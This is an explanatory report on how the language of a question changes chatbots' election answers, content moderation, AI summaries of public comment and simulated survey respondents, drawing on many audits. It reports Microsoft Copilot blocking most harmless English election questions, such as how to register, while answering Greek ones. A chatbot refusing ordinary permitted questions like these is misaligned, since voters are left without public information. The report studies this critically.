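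Tests with harder or broader questions found many more errors. In the Brennan Center's test, a third of the answers contained a factual error, and half had either an error or a bad citation, though the chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them about the news, and nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

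*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post test in which the newspaper asked six chatbots for about 3,000 personal voter guides in October. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48 percent of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so they gave the correct district in about 41 percent of cases. One guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate race that was not taking place.

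### The first Spanish test, in 2024

Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which work together as the AI Democracy Projects, compared AI models' answers to election questions in English and Spanish. They did this with Factchequeado, which checks claims that circulate among Latino communities. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that 52 percent of the Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43 percent of the English ones.

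The test was small. Five models each answered 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, which gives 125 answers per language and a difference of about 11 answers between Spanish and English. The article's summary box gives slightly different figures, half for Spanish and 40 percent for English. Most of the models did worse in Spanish, with the widest gaps in Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did nearly the same in both languages.

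The error rates for Spanish in 2024 and 2026, 52 and 18 percent, aren't directly comparable because the two tests counted different things. In 2024 any false statement or broken link made an answer inaccurate, and the fact-checkers recorded omissions separately. They also included disputed subjects, such as access to electronic records of votes, on which Arizona's courts had not yet ruled. The 2026 audit graded ordinary questions about procedure in ten states and gave the models web search. Models have very probably improved, as the two rounds of the States United study suggest for English, but the two Spanish tests can't show by how much.

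Some of the 2024 answers in Spanish also gave information about other countries, a failure that de la Fuente and colleagues do not report. Arizona lets some people vote only in federal elections because they have not provided documents proving their citizenship. When the testers asked in English what it means to be a "federal only voter", Llama 3 gave a wrong answer about US territories such as Puerto Rico. When they asked in Spanish, it described voting in Mexico. Claude told the Spanish-speaking user to contact the election authorities in "your country or region" and listed Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Few of the links in the Spanish answers worked, and some of those led to pages in English.

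Companies' safeguards were also weaker in Spanish. Anthropic had promised to refer voters to TurboVote, a voting information service. After seeing the results, it adjusted its systems so that questions in Spanish would trigger the referral more reliably.

The 2026 audit was unlikely to catch a chatbot answering about the wrong country, because nearly all its questions named the state and the researchers had set the user's location. A voter who types only "¿Puedo votar por correo?" ("Can I vote by mail?") gives the model much less information about which country they mean.

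## How does the language of a question change political answers in other countries?

Outside the United States, the language of a question can change whether a chatbot answers, which sources it uses and which country's laws it describes. Chatbots do not always perform best in English. In one test of seven languages, they failed most often in Russian and least often in French, with English in the middle. Most of the studies compare national languages, so their findings apply more to migrants and citizens of smaller countries than to speakers of Welsh or Basque.

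### Copilot's election block

In spring 2024, the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur reported that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot would help produce election propaganda. Microsoft promised safeguards and, in May, apparently added an election block. Users who triggered it saw a message that Copilot couldn't respond and a suggestion to look at Bing's search results.

In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested how evenly the block worked. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about that year's US presidential election. They translated the questions from English into nine other European languages, had native speakers check the translations, and asked Copilot every version twice from a Dutch IP address.

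Copilot blocked 93 percent of the English questions about the European election but only 23 percent of the Greek ones. On the US election, it blocked 96 percent in English and 20 percent in German. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, since Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish, which has fewer speakers. All ten languages in the audit are official languages of the European Union, so it did not cover minority languages such as Catalan or Sámi.

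In a smaller test in five languages, the researchers changed only the election-related words in each question. Copilot blocked 91 percent of the versions about the US and 72 percent of those about the EU. The difference was larger in Dutch, where Copilot blocked 74 percent of the questions about the US and 39 percent of those about the EU, whose elections Dutch speakers could vote in.

Chatbots can harm voters by blocking too many election questions or too few. A Greek citizen living in Amsterdam who asks in English how to register would probably get no answer, although the question is harmless and the rules are public. If she asks in Greek, she would probably get an answer, but it might be wrong. When the researchers tested ChatGPT, which blocked almost no election questions at the time, it answered that voting in European elections is not compulsory in any member state, although it is in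 Belgium. Google's Gemini blocked 98 percent of the election questions.

Stanusch and colleagues prefer a strict block in every language unless companies have other effective safeguards. But they did not grade Copilot's answers, so their audit can't show whether English or Greek speakers were better off. A block is most useful where a chatbot's answers are worst, so if Copilot answered best in English, as the chatbots in the 2026 American audit did, Microsoft was blocking most heavily in the language where voters needed it least.

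Three months later, the researchers asked Copilot the 50 European questions again in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. It now blocked roughly 30 percent of them in each language, down from 90 percent in English and 80 percent in Polish. The gap between languages had narrowed mainly because Copilot blocked fewer questions in English and Polish. The researchers found this change by chance, and Microsoft had given little explanation for it.

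Microsoft still withholds some AI answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of 30 English questions about falsehoods that foreign states had spread. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed an AI summary for fewer than half of them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that had produced faulty summaries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. NPR asked only in English, so a Polish speaker who asks the same question may still get a faulty summary.

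### Party positions in Europe

When a chatbot does answer, the language it writes in can affect how it describes a party. German and Dutch voters can compare their views with the parties' on the public websites Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used the positions on these sites to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the 2025 national elections.

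Each model received a passage that set out a party's position and was asked where the party stood on the issue. Because the passage supplied the evidence, the test measures how well the model passes information on, not whether it can find it. Three other models then judged whether each answer matched the passage, avoided taking sides and was no more certain than the evidence allowed.

In the German test, the models averaged 97 percent when the passage was clear, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent when it contradicted another passage. The researchers also told the models to answer in English from German or Dutch evidence, and report that the failures changed with the language of the answer and the parties' names. A German citizen who would rather read about the parties in Turkish also needs answers in a different language from the evidence, but the study tested only English as the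 alternative.

In another European audit, *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Copilot neutral questions before the 2024 European election, using the main language of each of five countries. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. Because they asked the chatbots questions in only one language per country, a difference between, say, the Polish and Portuguese answers could reflect national politics as easily as language.

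### False claims in seven languages

In January 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and offers AI developers data on false claims, tested ten leading chatbots on falsehoods in the news in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). An answer counted as a failure if it repeated the false claim or was not a real response. The failure rate was 55 percent in Russian, 51 in Chinese, 48 in Spanish, 43 in English and German, 39 in Italian and 34 in French.

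These rates combine non-answers, which leave users no better informed, with false claims, which users may believe. The models tested are also old now, but NewsGuard ran a narrower comparison in 2026 that counted only false claims.

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. They asked about each claim once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33 percent of the 220 Mandarin answers and 24 percent of the 220 English ones, a difference of about 20 answers.

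When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence that they had. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The chatbots tested used stock phrases of Chinese state propaganda in 18 percent of Mandarin answers, compared with 7 percent of English ones.

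ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English, against the trend. Each chatbot gave only 20 such answers per language, so when Meta's rate rose from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin, it gave five false answers instead of two. NewsGuard lists Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2 among the versions it tested, and both are much older than the Gemini and Grok models in the American audit from about the same time.

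Chatbots' answers in Mandarin should be compared with the other sources a Mandarin speaker would have used. NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots tested in English rejected false claims about three quarters of the time and missed them less often than the first page of search results did. They did not run this comparison in Mandarin, where censorship and state media also affect what a search engine can find.

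### How a few outlets can dominate a language

If independent outlets publish little in a language or about a place, a chatbot that searches the web will get most of its results from the few sources that publish a lot. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

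The NewsGuard results on Taiwan fit this explanation. Chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in 38 percent of Mandarin answers and 33 percent of English ones. For claims about the West, the figures were 25 percent in Mandarin and 15 percent in English. Chatbots therefore repeated false claims about Taiwan in English more often than false claims about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap.

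The same imbalance can enter a model through its training text. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of web text for passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

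The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on articles that the Chinese government had scripted, to test whether such text changes a model's answers. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text also pushed the answers in that direction, but less strongly. The effect of the scripted articles was largest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

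For commercial models, whose training data is private, the researchers compared answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. On their project website, the researchers report similar results for newer models.

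*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that handle both images and text. The models followed the Chinese state's framing in 16 percent of cases when prompted in Chinese and 6 percent when prompted in English. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model in the study. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, so prompting in Chinese mostly led to more slanted answers rather than refusals.

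Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries beyond China, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways. But it fits the researchers' expectation that governments influence models most when a language has little training text and most of its speakers live in one state. Spanish is much better protected than Turkmen because outlets in many countries write in it.

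In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured what share of each language's web text comes from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. This includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose editorial line the government controls. The table gives some of the highest shares, with Russian and Chinese for comparison.

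| Language | Pages from state media, as % of all pages | Government-controlled outlets, as % of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4 | 0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Russian | 1.0 | not given |
| Chinese | 0.2 | not given |

The Russian and Chinese governments publish a great deal, but their languages also have many other pages. In a small language, a few outlets can supply a large share of the text. This need not be harmful. In Scottish Gaelic and Māori, the state media are independent public broadcasters, and without them a model would have even less good text to learn from. The "controlled" label also covers outlets with very different views. Since 2025 it has included the US government's Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur,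 so the Uyghur pages labeled "controlled" don't all follow Beijing's line.

The Chinese figure counts only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues found that just 12 percent of their matches came from known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent, the same as the figure in the table. The two studies used different collections of text, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that counting only the outlets' own pages misses most of the state's writing, because other sites copy it.

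Li and colleagues also tested how a model's answers change when it is given state media articles along with the question. They asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belonged to. Articles from one claimant's state media moved the answers towards that country's claim. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreign readers. When the models were given articles from all the claimants, their answers differed less between languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

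### Searching in more than one language

When the pages available in one language are few or one-sided, a chatbot can sometimes get around the problem by searching in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about cases in which the only article refuting a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it for him.

*COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models can combine information from different languages. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, built 200 puzzles whose clues are in different languages. In one, a model has to find the town that links a church named only in French and a churchman named only in Serbian. Ten models received every puzzle in English, in Chinese and in a language connected to one of the clues. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7 percent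 correct, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash did worst, with 33.8 percent.

Only 5.8 percent of the errors the researchers could classify came from the model sticking to the user's language or falling back on English. In 22.2 percent, the model switched to a language that didn't help. In 37.8 percent, it searched in some of the languages it needed but stopped before trying them all. In most of the rest, it used the right languages but failed to find or connect the evidence.

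Neither English nor Chinese was consistently the best language to ask in. For V4 Flash, the gap between the best and worst languages was 11.5 percentage points. Starting in a language connected to a clue raised accuracy slightly but also led more models into the wrong language later in the search.

These puzzles are much more obscure than a typical election question, which one official page can often answer. But the models could also spend up to six hours and 1,000 steps on each puzzle, far longer than a chatbot normally takes. A chatbot that runs one or two quick searches may well stay in the user's language more often than these models did.

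### Another country's law

A chatbot can also answer accurately about the wrong country. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as taxes, labour rights and public services. One was "Legal protections for freedom of expression". They gave each prompt in English and Chinese to four American and three Chinese models, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

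The table shows the results when the researchers added no instructions of their own. The percentages combine all seven models, with 420 answers in each language, and are calculated from the published figures for the American and Chinese groups.

| Rules in the answer | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| China's | 51% | 4% |
| The United States' | 1% | 24% |
| Another single country's | under 1% | 1% |
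| Several countries' | 12% | 46% |
| No particular country's | 35% | 25% |

A Mandarin speaker in Vancouver who wants to criticise her city council in public might first ask a chatbot, in Chinese, how the law protects freedom of expression. If it responds as the chatbots in the study did, she has about an even chance of getting an answer about Chinese law and about a one in three chance of getting general principles. She would almost never get an answer about Canadian law alone, since only one of the study's 420 answers in Chinese used the rules of a single country other than China or the United States. If she doesn't notice which country the answer is about, she may think she has less protection than she does and keep quiet.

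An English speaker in Vancouver has a milder problem. About a quarter of the English answers gave only American rules, but nearly half compared several countries, which at least lets her see that the answer depends on where she lives.

When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English answers used American rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers used China's. A voice assistant that has to reply in a sentence or two may also push a model to use one country's rules. All seven models leaned toward American rules in English and China's rules in Chinese, so the developer's home country can't explain the pattern. Wang and Suresh suggest that Chinese legal terms may appear in training text mostly alongside Chinese institutions, but their study can't confirm this.

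The prompts were bare phrases that deliberately left out clues to the user's country, such as a mention of Vancouver or a Canadian agency. People usually give more context. Some apps also use the customer's location, but the researchers queried the models directly and supplied no location. A second annotator checked 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83 percent of them, so individual labels are less certain than the overall pattern, which is large.

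None of Wang and Suresh's printed sample prompts is about how to vote, but Llama 3 made the same mistake in the 2024 Arizona test when it described voting in Mexico. A model that guesses the country from the language alone could pick more wrong countries in Spanish than in Chinese, because Spanish is the main language of many countries.

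## Are people heard equally when AI moderates, summarises or simulates public opinion?

Platforms use AI to decide which posts stay up, government departments use it to sort public comments, and some researchers use it to simulate survey respondents instead of asking real people. Many speakers of low-resource languages say that platforms remove their harmless posts and leave abuse up, but companies publish too little for outsiders to measure how often either happens. AI summaries tend to leave out unusual views, and simulated members of a group disagree with each other much less than real members do.

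### Two kinds of moderation error

A moderation filter can remove a post that breaks no rule, or leave up one that does. Either error can drive people out of public debate. Someone whose posts keep disappearing may stop writing, and so may someone who gets threats that nobody takes down.

Filters typically score each post for how likely it is to break the rules and remove those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. A filter that handles a language badly can miss more abuse and remove more harmless posts at the same time, because its scores are worse at separating the two. It may give a low score to an insult that was missing from its training data and a high score to an ordinary word that appeared there mostly in abusive posts.

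The invented figures below show how one filter, using the same cut-off for both languages, handles 1,000 English and 1,000 Quechua posts. In each language, 100 posts break the rules.

| | English | Quechua |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless posts removed | 18 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of removed posts that were harmless | 17% | 60% |

Quechua speakers see four times as much abuse and have five times as many harmless posts removed. Raising the filter's cut-off would restore some of the 90 harmless posts but leave up more than 40 abusive ones. The platform might not notice the problem, because if only one post in a hundred were in Quechua, the filter would still classify about 97 percent of all posts correctly.

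### Moderation in four languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, has published the fullest comparison of moderation in low-resource languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) covers Quechua, Tamil, Swahili and the Maghrebi Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. It draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, roundtables with 39 specialists in language technology, and interviews with 69 people, including moderators, platform staff and content creators.

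In the survey, 41 percent of respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 58 percent for Tamil users, 42 percent for Quechua users, 41 percent for Maghrebi Arabic users and 22 percent for Swahili users. In every group, at least three quarters were worried about hate speech in their region.

These figures are users' own reports and don't show how often the platforms were wrong. Many Swahili users whose posts disappeared said they had broken the rules, while about two thirds of the Tamil users whose posts disappeared thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions. Local civil society groups distributed the survey, so it may have reached people with more complaints than most. It also had no comparison group of English-language users, so it can't show that removals are more common in these languages.

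The interviews are stronger evidence because they explain how errors arise. Former Quechua moderators had to apply rules that the company translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. The rules included offensive terms that meant nothing in Quechua. A representative of one platform said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some moderators of Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English, and nobody told them the original language. Moderators also said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about half a minute for each.

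Elswah and colleagues found three approaches to writing the rules.

| Approach | Platforms | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: one set of rules for everyone | Meta, X, YouTube | Easier to apply, and meant to resist government pressure | Misses local meanings and kinds of abuse |
| Local: some rules vary by region or country | TikTok, Reddit, Quora, ShareChat | Closer to local culture | Can silence people who challenge local norms |
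| Multi-country: one language, with rules and moderators for each country | JamiiForums (Tanzania) | Fits each country's law and way of speaking | Hard to run on a large scale |

Under the global approach, Tamil users said platforms left up caste-based harassment because rules written in the United States did not list caste as a ground for attacks. TikTok's local approach let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. TikTok also removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allowed the same video from Tunisia.

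Local rules could therefore help a minority when American policy writers have never heard of the insults used against it, but they could also hurt a minority whose views offend the local majority. They don't solve the problem of dialect either. Under both the global and local approaches, companies assumed that anyone who spoke a language could moderate all its varieties, so a Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most of the Swahili content. JamiiForums relies mainly on human moderators who know each country, but it has only about three million users.

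### Getting around the filters

Many users found ways to avoid moderation. Maghrebi Arabic speakers used a watermelon emoji for Palestine, replaced letters with numbers or wrote Arabic without its dots. Tamil speakers put asterisks or spaces inside words and blurred political symbols in pictures. When platforms ignored complaints about abuse, users in North and East Africa organised large groups to report the same post at once, or asked civil society organisations with contacts at the platform to intervene.

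Some Quechua speakers switched from Spanish to Quechua because platforms often did not moderate Quechua posts. This let them discuss subjects that a Spanish filter might have caught. But they also had little protection, and users reported more harassment when they wrote in Quechua than in Spanish.

These tactics keep people in the conversation, but posts with disguised spelling are harder to find, and some readers won't understand them. Disguised words are rare in the data that developers use to train filters, so the filters become less reliable as more people use such words. Groups can also use mass reporting just as effectively to silence opponents.

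### Is a shortage of data to blame?

Platforms told Elswah and colleagues that they lacked the training data to build good filters for these languages. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, tested that explanation by interviewing 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages or on related Indian ones. The experts agreed that data was scarce but said the companies were partly to blame.

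People write a great deal in Swahili and Tamil on social media, but the platforms control access to their posts. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers search public posts, and TikTok limits its research access to the United States and Europe. A professor in Tanzania described how the terms used in Kenyan hate speech had changed from a word meaning "spots" in the 2007–08 election to the title of a popular song in 2022, but could not study the change without access to old or new posts.

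The experts also blamed low investment. Someone who had worked at Meta said its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87 percent of its misinformation budget on the United States, home to 10 percent of its users. A Quechua linguist said that when their group approached Google about building text collections, the company suggested they do it as volunteers.

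The experts argued that more text would not remove every fault, because developers designed many tools around English. One common step cuts words down to their roots, so that "beautiful" becomes "beauty". In Tamil, this can turn a word for "nipples" that is common in sexual harassment into one for "sprout", so the filter misses the post. A Swahili researcher said Google's Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, treated "fat" as an insult although it can be a compliment in parts of Africa.

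The study did not measure the accuracy of any filter, and many of the experts would benefit from open data and more funding. But six of them worked in company safety teams or for firms that sell moderation tools, and several of those six described the same priorities. Some of the technical faults apply only to older designs, because newer language models don't reduce words to their roots. The argument about data control is most convincing for languages with tens of millions of speakers online. Quechua is mainly a spoken language with no fixed spelling, so opening the platforms' archives would probably help it less.

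### African American English and the appearance of anger

In the best-known study of how filters treat dialect, from 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that filters trained on common collections of hate speech were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had marked harmless phrases in the dialect as toxic, and the filters reproduced this bias. Labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was in.

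Language models now do some moderation, but direct tests of whether the newest ones still over-flag African American English are hard to find. The closest recent evidence is about detecting emotion. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested several emotion detectors on texts with more or fewer features of the dialect. SpanEmo, a specialised program, wrongly detected emotions 25 percent of the time in texts with few of these features and 60 percent of the time in texts with many. The more accurate models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and wrongly detected joy less often. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a version of it adapted by another company missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in the dialect as in standard English.

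If a moderation filter treats anger as a sign of abuse, this error would affect the people it moderates. The weakness seems not to be limited to older programs, because the six open-weight models labelled the tone of many posts differently after someone rewrote them in standard English. However, neither study measured whether posts were removed, and a platform can ask a language model whether a post breaks a rule without asking how angry it sounds.

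### Public comments and the summaries officials read

US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations and invite comments before finalising them. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies. Agencies accepted 25 percent of the comments they answered and partly accepted another 11 percent. When agencies added a new provision, they used the wording of 26 percent of the comments matched to it. A comment left out of a summary can therefore lose a chance to change a rule.

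At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a tool called *Consult* that sorts consultation responses into topics and shows them to policymakers on a dashboard. The Department for Transport evaluated its own consultation tool and found it accurate. It also checked whether the tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics. In British law these include race and disability but not language, so such a check could miss lower accuracy for people who write in weak English.

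No published study appears to test these tools on comments in minority languages or dialects. The closest, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), tests summaries of speeches by elected politicians. It used five language models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. For each debate, the models wrote one set of English summaries from the original multilingual speeches and another from the official English translation.

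They then had a different model reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary, and compared the result with the original speech. This catches mistakes that ordinary scoring misses. In an invented debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, close to the 0.79 of a faithful summary. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the faithful one 0.77.

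The summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less data, even when the model worked from the official English translation. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translated smaller languages through a third language. Or the measurement may have been at fault, because the software that compared the reconstruction with the original speech may also handle smaller languages badly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that weakness, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

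Speaking order mattered more than language. Summaries from four of the five models, all but GPT-5, underrepresented some speakers because of when they spoke, and those from two small models left out many people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced the effect of speaking order but did little for speakers of other languages. At a public hearing with an interpreter, Spanish speakers could face both problems if officials scheduled them all together in the middle of the agenda.

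Other studies define a minority by its opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected Americans' written views on public questions and had 18 models summarise them. A small program trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary covered each person's view, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question about tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. For an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

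The 0.08 gap is about as large as the overall difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. The group's size did not cause it, because random groups of the same relative size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The judging program's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, so they are better for comparing groups than for judging one summary. The study included only people living in the United States and did not report results by language or dialect. If speakers of a minority language also hold unusual views, perhaps because a rule affects them differently, they could be disadvantaged by both their language and their views.

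The evidence on race is thinner. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested three models' summaries of interviews about people's lives. With one small Llama model, the summaries were closer in meaning to the interviews of white men than to those of Black men and women. With a larger Llama, the only significant gap was between white men and white women. The parliamentary and tariff studies used clean written text, but a summary of a recorded meeting could also carry over errors from its transcript, and speech recognisers make more errors with Black speakers.

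AI summaries should be compared with how public comments are handled now. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models can group and summarise thousands of contributions that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators, though it concedes that summaries often under-represent minority views. An office without a Hmong speaker may currently read no Hmong comments, so even a flawed summary could be an improvement. The risk is greater where the software replaces staff who would have read the comments.

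### Asking a model instead of people

Some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer surveys as if it were a person of a given age, race or nationality. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. The people answered as themselves or as they imagined someone from another group would. The researchers checked which kind of human answer the models' imitations were closer to.

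For some groups, the models sounded more like outsiders than members of the group. Asked about immigration while posing as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people. When the models were asked what life is like for the group, the pattern was strongest for white, non-binary and visually impaired people, and inconsistent for Black and Asian people. The study therefore does not show that models misportray every minority more than the majority.

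The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members in nearly every comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible answers across 100 attempts. Wang and colleagues call this flattening and attribute it to training that rewards the most likely text. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its answers more varied, but on most measures it began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

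A study of newer models, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It compared answers simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models with real answers to a large US survey and a survey of 63 countries, and found that the models exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks in the real answers, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated ones.

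The same error can flatten differences within groups and exaggerate differences between them. Suppose six of ten people in one group support a proposal, and four of ten in another. A model that has learned each group's typical answer might predict yes for all ten members of the first group and no for all ten of the second. The total, ten of twenty in favour, is correct. But group membership explains 4 percent of the variation in the real answers and 100 percent in the simulated ones, and the simulation omits the views of all eight people who disagreed with most of their group. The model is right about 12 of the 20 individuals, no better than a table listing each group's most common answer.

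Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in the real surveys. No model predicted individuals' answers to the US questions better than such a table, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. But when asked for percentages instead of a single answer, the models came close to the national totals, differing from the US results by 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The exaggeration was no smaller in the more capable models, and in half of the US cases it would have led someone to pick the wrong group as the one with the strongest views.

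Those accurate totals are part of the case for simulated respondents, and they fit an earlier finding by Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) about US political surveys. Simulations are also quick and cheap, and Wang and colleagues accept that they may be reasonable for testing a questionnaire or when questions would distress real participants. Simulations also improve when models have better information about each person. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites work in which models read a two-hour interview with each person, then matched that person's survey answers 85 percent as well as the person matched their own answers two weeks later.

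This defence is weakest for the people whom ordinary surveys already miss. A model needs good evidence about Hmong speakers to simulate them well, and if that evidence existed, there would be less reason to simulate them. The interview method requires someone to talk to each person for two hours, though the model could later answer questions that the interviewer did not ask. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* also reports that further training on survey data can erase differences between cultures, so that remedy may not work. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents a method for generating survey answers, warns that the generated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

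Simulated comments on regulations show a similar gap. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models how a proposed rule should change, only 18 to 30 percent of the feedback matched points that human commenters had raised. Most models agreed most often with the government's claims (up to 68 percent of the time) and least often with those of labour unions (as little as 26 percent). Assigning the models personas did not remove the skew. The models also rarely argued from lived experience, such as a worker's account of how a rule would affect her shifts, and officials may have no other way to learn about such effects.

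## How well do election offices' automated tools serve minority voters?

Automated translation has helped at least one US election office publish far more in Spanish, with bilingual staff checking the drafts. Other offices have put unchecked translations on their websites, some of them nonsense, and current tools offer little to speakers of Navajo and other mainly spoken languages. Offices also use software to check whether voters have moved, whether they are citizens and whether they signed their own ballots. Most of that software compares records without AI. Where researchers have counted the software's mistakes by race, minority voters were more likely to be affected by them.

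### Which places have to translate

In most of the country, an election office may publish everything in English only. Congress added Section 203 to the Voting Rights Act in 1975 to end this practice in places where many citizens could not follow an election in English. It covers only people of Spanish heritage, Asian Americans, American Indians and Alaska Natives. It does not cover communities that speak Haitian Creole or Amharic, however large they are or however poor their members' English.

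The Census Bureau applies two tests to each language group to decide which places the law covers. A county (in some states, a town) passes the first test if more than 5 percent of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to the group and have limited English. A county containing any part of an Indian reservation also passes if more than 5 percent of the reservation's Native voting-age citizens belong to the group and have limited English. A whole state can pass only under the 5 percent rule. The second test requires the share of the group who did not finish fifth grade to be higher than the national rate.

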